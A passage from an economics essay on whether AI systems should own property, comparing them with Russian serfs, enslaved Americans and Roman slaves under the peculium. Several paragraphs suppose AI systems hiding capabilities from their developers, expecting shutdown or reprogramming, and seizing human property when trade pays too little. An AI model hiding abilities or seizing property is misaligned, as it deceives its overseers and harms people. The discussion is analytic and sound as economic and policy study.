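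All of this is harder for a single country because investors can put their new money elsewhere. This mobility is probably already the main reason governments tax income from capital less than income from work. Trammell and Patel add that owners may one day be able to run machines in international waters or in space, where no country can tax them. They hope AI will help governments agree on a common tax by detecting cheating quickly and making promises between countries easier to enforce.

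Sharing wealth between countries would also require a common tax. A fund for Americans would do nothing for people in Kenya or Bangladesh, where most families have almost no capital and where imported machines could no longer raise wages. Paying everyone on Earth 20,000 dollars a year would take about 164 trillion dollars, well over the world's current yearly output.

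## What changes if AI systems are themselves the unfree workers

Proposals for a public fund, individual shares or a tax on capital all treat AI systems as property, and differ only in which people should own them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems own property themselves, which they expect to make people richer as well as safer.

### Four faults of unfree labour

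An essay for the Windfall Trust describes four ways in which slavery and serfdom held back growth. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard. They also invent little, because their owners would own the inventions too, and owners may resist inventions that make their workers less valuable. They cannot move to the jobs where their work is worth most. And they cannot make binding contracts or pay damages, so the law can influence them only through their owners.

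Their example of a worker in the wrong job is an OpenAI model that could do valuable research at Anthropic, but OpenAI would be unlikely to let it work there. They add that an unpaid AI system can't learn from wages which work is most valuable, so an AI as capable as Einstein might spend its time answering customer complaints.

They accept that unfree labour often made owners very rich. They see this as part of the problem, because a few owners with much to lose will defend the system against a public in which each person loses only a little.

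AI systems could hold property, make contracts, and sue anyone who harmed or threatened them. A company that trained a system might still receive a share of its earnings. If AI systems became very rich, governments could tax them as they tax rich people.

Some of the evidence in the essay is weak. Energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany, but the East Germans also had older equipment and received wages. The essay attributes 40 to 60 percent of Soviet food to the 3 percent of farmland that stayed private, but families fed many of their animals with fodder from the collective farms. The Russian emancipation of 1861 is a much better test.

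### Russia after 1861

According to the Windfall Trust essay, the end of serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18 percent and its industrial output by between 39 and 86 percent. These estimates come from *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017), which compares 46 provinces before and after the reform. Serfs made up 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia in 1858, ranging from 0.1 percent in Arkhangelsk to 83 percent in Mogilev. Most of the others were state peasants, who had no private lord. After 1861, harvests improved more where there had been many serfs, as expected if the reform made farming more productive.

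Provinces with many serfs may have differed in other ways, so the economists allowed each province its own long-run trend. They also used Catherine the Great's confiscation of the Church's estates and serfs in the eighteenth century. Because of it, provinces where monasteries had owned a lot of land had fewer private serfs a century later, for reasons unrelated to the reform. In an average province, the harvest per unit of seed rose by 16.5 percent, about as much as it would normally rise in forty years.

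Markevich and Zhuravskaya think the main cause was the end of what economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a serf family grows 100 bushels and owes its lord 40. If it works harder and grows 120, the lord sees the larger harvest and raises the dues to 60, so the family still keeps only 60 bushels. The reform fixed the dues, so the family would now keep 80. Three quarters of the gain came within ten years, according to the American Economic Association's *This land is my land* (2018), a summary of the published study.

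Emancipation raised productivity only in provinces where lords had been unable to commit to steady dues, and not where they already kept to long-standing agreements. Unfree workers may therefore work harder if they trust a promise that they can keep whatever they produce beyond what they owe. The transfer of land to peasant communes later undid nearly half of the gain, because many communes periodically redistributed plots and a family could lose land it had improved.

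The 18 percent figure for GDP is calculated from these results. Markevich and Zhuravskaya averaged the rises of 16.5 percent in farming and 38.5 percent in industry, weighted by the size of each sector. The average is only about 18 percent because industry was so small. They assumed that services such as trade and transport grew as fast as the rest of the economy. Their alternative figures, which assume no jump in services, imply a gain nearer 12 percent. The published figure is 17.7 percent, so Salib and Goldstein quote it correctly, but it depends heavily on the assumption about services.

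The range for industry mixes two measures. The 39 percent is the main estimate of the gain in an average province. The 86 percent comes from the method that uses Church land, and compares provinces whose share of serfs differed by a typical amount (one standard deviation). The main estimate for that comparison is 19 percent. The Church-land method implies that industrial output in an average province more than tripled, a result the economists do not treat as typical of the whole country.

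The estimates have also shrunk over time. In an earlier summary, VoxEU's *Serfdom and Russian economic development*, freeing the serfs raised industrial output by 60 percent, and Russia would have been twice as rich by 1913 if it had freed them in 1820. In the 2017 draft, it would have been about one and a half times as rich. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) conclude that the provinces with many serfs only partly caught up with the others. Still, freeing the serfs raised output in every version.

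### The American South after 1865

American emancipation had the opposite effect on farm output. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025) cites estimates that output fell by a third in the slave states between 1860 and 1880. Freed people worked fewer hours, and many women left the fields to look after their homes and children. Planters offered about two and a half times the usual pay to those who would keep working in gangs, where field labour was fast and closely supervised, but few accepted.

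The claim that unfree workers make little effort does not fit the cotton South, where an owner could weigh what each person picked. Henry Bibb, who escaped from slavery, described an owner who offered prizes for picking cotton and later punished people who picked less than they had shown they could. This was the ratchet effect backed by violence, and it worked because each person's output was easy to measure. Russian lords had much more trouble judging how hard a family had worked.

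Hornbeck and Logan argue that emancipation still brought a large economic gain, because the work had cost enslaved people far more than it produced. The gain from freeing one person is

gain = c − r

Here c is the yearly cost of the work to the person who does it, and r is what the owner pays for it each year. Hornbeck and Logan put r at 60 dollars per enslaved person, children included. About 30 went on food, clothing and shelter, and the other 30 was the yearly cost of the purchase price. Owners bought workers until the last one added only as much as he or she cost, so r is also the value of what that last worker produced. A free person on a Southern farm earned about 40 dollars, which Hornbeck and Logan take as the cost of the work to a free person, since a free person could refuse it.

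The lowest estimate of c is 100 dollars, two and a half times the free income of 40 dollars. When one person becomes free, output falls by 20 dollars, from 60 to 40, but the cost of the work falls by 60 dollars, from 100 to 40. The net gain is 40 dollars, which equals c − r.

| What the estimate of c includes | c | Gain per person | Gain for 4 million people, as a share of 1860 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
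| Extra pay for gang labour | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| Also control over people's time outside work | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| The value people place on their lives | $420 | $360 | 35% |

The last row uses studies of how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, which suggest that people value their lives at about 150 years' income. Here that comes to 6,000 dollars, or 420 dollars a year at 7 percent interest. Equating enslavement with the loss of a life is the most debatable step, but the first row leaves out violence and the separation of families.

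Hornbeck and Logan say that emancipation was worth the equivalent of a 4 to 35 percent rise in national productivity, though they do not mean that measured output rose by that much. Total output may have risen a little if freed people could move to better jobs, as in Allen and colleagues' model, where the gain is 9.1 percent.

### Whether a machine's work costs it anything

Hornbeck and Logan note that economists studying ordinary capital usually count only the costs the owner bears, such as wear. A loom bears no cost of its own when it weaves. If the same is true of an AI system, its owner already pays the full cost of its work in chips, electricity and repairs, so c equals r and freeing the system brings no gain of this kind.

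The result changes if the system has interests that its work harms. In the earlier example, a year of a machine's work cost 55 dollars under competition. Suppose the system would give up 10 dollars to avoid that work. The full cost is then 65 dollars, and the formula gives a loss of 10 dollars a year for each system. An owner would still use it for a task worth 60 dollars, which does 5 dollars more harm than good. If 100 million such systems were running, the loss would be 1 billion dollars a year, and cheaper chips would increase it because owners would run more systems. Hornbeck and Logan make the same point about the cotton gin, which expanded the use of enslaved labour and could therefore have done more economic harm than good.

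Nobody knows how to measure c, the burden of the work on the worker, for an AI system. Hornbeck and Logan could estimate it from the choices of freed people, who turned down high pay to avoid gang labour. An AI company can train a system to accept any work for nothing or to demand very high pay for it, so the system's choices may reflect its training more than the burden of the work.

People also disagree about what should count as a cost. In the comments on *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, the writer Matthew Barnett counts the preferences of AI systems even if the systems have no conscious experience. One reader replied that only beings that can feel matter morally, and asked whether a corporation that prefers profit would also count. On that reader's view, c − r is zero for an AI system that feels nothing, whatever it chooses. The reader would rather not create any systems that can feel, which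 would avoid the cost.

Training could also make a system want to serve. Under the formula, its servitude would then count as harmless, or even as a benefit. Barnett objects that we would be horrified if parents had a child genetically engineered to want only to serve them. The objection is strong if AI systems are enough like people, which is the point in dispute.

### What remains of the four faults

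A zero in Hornbeck and Logan's formula would not refute Salib and Goldstein. Hornbeck and Logan assume that owners already get as much as they can from each worker, so they leave out any output that owners lose through poor incentives. Salib and Goldstein's four faults mostly concern that lost output, and whether AI would have those faults depends partly on how AI comes to do any work.

An employer pays for effort because the worker would rather do something else with the time. An AI company grades a system's answers during training and adjusts the system to produce more answers like the good ones, then decides how much computing power to use on each task. A wage would not make a system with no aims of its own work harder, because such a system does not withhold effort.

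A system with aims might hide an ability that the company would otherwise exploit or train away, as a serf might hide part of the harvest. The Windfall Trust essay lists hidden capabilities among the faults of current systems. But a company can give the same task to a thousand copies and compare the results, which no lord could do with a family. The company is in the planter's position when the work is easy to check, like software that must pass a test. It is closer to the Russian lord's position when the work is hard to check, like advice on a merger that may take ten years to prove right or wrong. Wages alone would not help there, because a customer who cannot judge the advice cannot pay more for good advice. A share in the eventual profits might help, if the system wanted the money.

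The argument that unfree labor holds back innovation is weaker when the workers are AI systems. The OpenAI agents that finished nearly half of their research tasks in October 2026 owned none of the results, and human engineers usually sign their inventions over to their employers too. Owners still have a reason to hold back some inventions. Slaveholders opposed machines that would have reduced the demand for enslaved workers, and an AI company might likewise delay a cheap model that would take customers from its expensive one. Rivals limit these delays because they don't have the same reason to wait.

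Copying AI systems removes much of the problem of unfree workers being kept in the wrong jobs. With enough chips, one copy of a model can answer complaints while another does research. If chips are scarce, the company earns most by using them for the best-paid work. But owners would still refuse to let their models work for rivals. Suppose a model's research is worth 100 to its owner and 130 to a competitor, but the owner would lose 50 in sales if the competitor improved. The owner keeps the model for itself, and the economy loses 30. A free AI system could take the better offer. A law requiring companies to license their models might have the same effect without giving AI systems any rights.

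The argument about legal accountability holds up best, because it does not depend on effort. Courts can make an owner pay for what an AI system does, but only if they can find the owner, and nobody may know who is running a copy of an open-weight model. Penalties against the system itself would achieve little under present law because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, a system with goals its owner dislikes already expects the owner to switch it off or reprogram it. Penalties could matter more to a system with property, because it would have something to lose.

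### The Roman peculium

Roman law made enslaved people's business dealings more reliable without letting them own anything. *Back to (for) the Future* (Deibel, 2021) explains that whatever an enslaved person earned belonged to the master, but the master did not have to pay the enslaved person's debts. This made other people unwilling to trade with enslaved people. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of the courts, solved the problem with the *peculium*, a fund that the master set aside and the enslaved person managed. It could contain money, land or even other enslaved people. Creditors could sue the master, but only up to the value of the fund.

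Suppose an enslaved man runs a wine shop with such a fund, and the shop fails with debts of 1,500 coins and 400 left. The suppliers can collect 400 from the master, and the rest of the master's property is safe. If the fund instead grows to 3,000, all of it belongs to the master. But a master who ordered a particular purchase is liable for that purchase in full.

Some legal scholars see Roman slave law as a model for AI agents that buy and sell. For example, a company could give an agent a fund of 10,000 dollars, which people could check before dealing with the agent. Deibel describes a proposal by Andrew Katz to hold the money in trust and add a rating system for businesses, but doubts whether an AI system could act as a trustee. Deibel uses the Roman rules mainly to show that the law has long treated some beings as both persons and things, and does not recommend a return to those rules.

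A small fund would let owners take the profits of a risky agent and leave most of the losses to others. If an agent with 10,000 dollars broke a contract and cost its customers a million, the customers would bear 990,000 themselves. For injuries, as opposed to debts, Roman masters had to pay the damages or hand the enslaved person over to the victim. Handing over a copy of an AI system would be no penalty, because the company would still have the original.

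A peculium was a fund that legally still belonged to the master, but it gave an enslaved manager a reason to work well, since many hoped to buy their freedom with it. A similar fund might motivate an AI system with aims of its own, but the incentive would depend on the owner's promise not to take the money back, as it did for Russian serfs. A freed Roman slave became a citizen but still owed the former master services. Deibel suggests that an AI system with legal rights would be in a similar position, because people made it and its technology would still depend on them. Salib and Goldstein's idea that an AI system would pay a share of its earnings to the company that made it is a similar arrangement.

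### AI systems as owners of capital

AI systems that kept their earnings could save and become owners of capital. How much they saved would depend on how scarce they were. If anyone could copy a system, competition would push its earnings down to the cost of its chips and electricity, leaving it nothing to save. A system could save if it earned more than that, for example because its model was better than its rivals' or because it founded a successful company. AI rights would then transfer to the system some of the rent that its owner would otherwise collect.

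The company would also want its training costs back. If a model costs 1 billion dollars to train and earns 300 million a year above its running costs for five years, the company needs two thirds of that 1.5 billion to break even, so the model could keep at most a third. Its position would be much like that of the Russian peasants who had to pay for part of their own freedom.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes making AI systems the legal owners of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing power they need to exist. They would own this property before they had earned any money. If each copy had this right, anyone who made a million copies would create a million claims on computing power. The paper leaves open how to count systems that can be copied.

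Salib and Goldstein argue that people would be better off anyway, because free AI workers would make the economy grow faster. In their example, AI systems consume half of all output, so people are better off once total output is more than twice what it would have been without AI rights. The table shows how long that would take.

| Yearly growth if companies own AI systems | Yearly growth with AI rights | Years until people's total income catches up |
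|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5% | 143 |
| 3% | 5% | 36 |
| 5% | 10% | 15 |
| 10% | 20% | 8 |

Until then, people would be poorer than they could have been. The example also assumes a permanently higher growth rate, while most of the Russian evidence concerns a single jump in output. A single rise of 18 percent would never make up for losing half of all income.

The AI share could also rise above half. An AI system does not need a house or a pension, so it might reinvest nearly everything it earns. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital, all capital earns 20 percent a year, and AI systems reinvest all their returns while people spend half of theirs. AI systems would own half of all capital after about 53 years and 99 percent after about 106. People's wealth would still grow by 10 percent a year, reaching about 156 times its starting value after 53 years. The human share would shrink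 through a form of the leakage that Beren expects from newcomers.

### Barnett's aristocrats

Barnett thinks people could accept such a future if it came peacefully. He quotes Beren's account of the landed aristocracy but draws a more optimistic conclusion from it. Most of the new industrial wealth did not come at the aristocrats' expense, and many of them did well by investing in industry. Barnett expects that people could likewise lose most of their relative power and still live better.

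The British records support him on the aristocrats, whose fortunes kept pace with output per person until about the First World War. But he compares all of humanity with a class that owned most of the land. A person with no shares or savings is more like a Highland tenant or a handloom weaver, many of whom lost their livelihoods while the country grew richer. For much of the period, aristocrats could also use their great influence over Parliament to defend their property. People might not have that advantage if AI systems owned most wealth.

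One reader objected that AI systems would probably never earn more than their running costs, while people would start with all the wealth. The aristocracy lost its lead because other people earned wages and profits, so on this view the human lead would last. Barnett replied that freed people in America also began with almost nothing and lived by paid work, and that AI systems might earn more than their costs while they were still scarce. Freed people gained from wages but remained far poorer than the families who had enslaved them, which suggests that wages alone may not quickly turn AI systems into large owners.

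Other readers doubted that powerful AI systems would respect human property at all. In the discussion of *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, one compared people who hope for cooperation to a gorilla or an ant imagining how an approaching human will treat it. Barnett had argued that people exploit animals largely because they cannot negotiate with them, but the reader pointed out that American slaveholders could talk with the people they enslaved. Barnett's better examples are large countries that trade with small ones instead of invading them, because in those cases the stronger side gains by leaving the weaker one alone.

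Salib and Goldstein base their case for safety on gains from trade. They compare the present situation between humans and AI systems to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They argue that a treaty not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the victim could not sue afterwards. Many small contracts, such as one trading computing power for a cancer drug, would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

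Suppose an AI system could either seize property worth 500, after subtracting the damage from a fight, or earn 30 a year by trading with people. At 5 percent interest, the trade is worth 600, so the system does better by keeping the peace. If the gain from trade falls to 10 a year, the trade is worth only 200, and the system does better by fighting, unless the fight would do more damage or the system might lose. The safety of human property would therefore depend on what people still had to sell.

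A reader of a post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people keep an advantage in making some goods, and it mentioned the economic idea of "cost disease". As factories became more productive, manufactured goods became cheaper, and services that were hard to automate took up more of people's spending. If AI made most things very cheap, buyers might spend more on whatever only people can provide. But if AI systems held most of the money, people could earn a living this way only if AI systems wanted such things, or if enough other people could still afford them.
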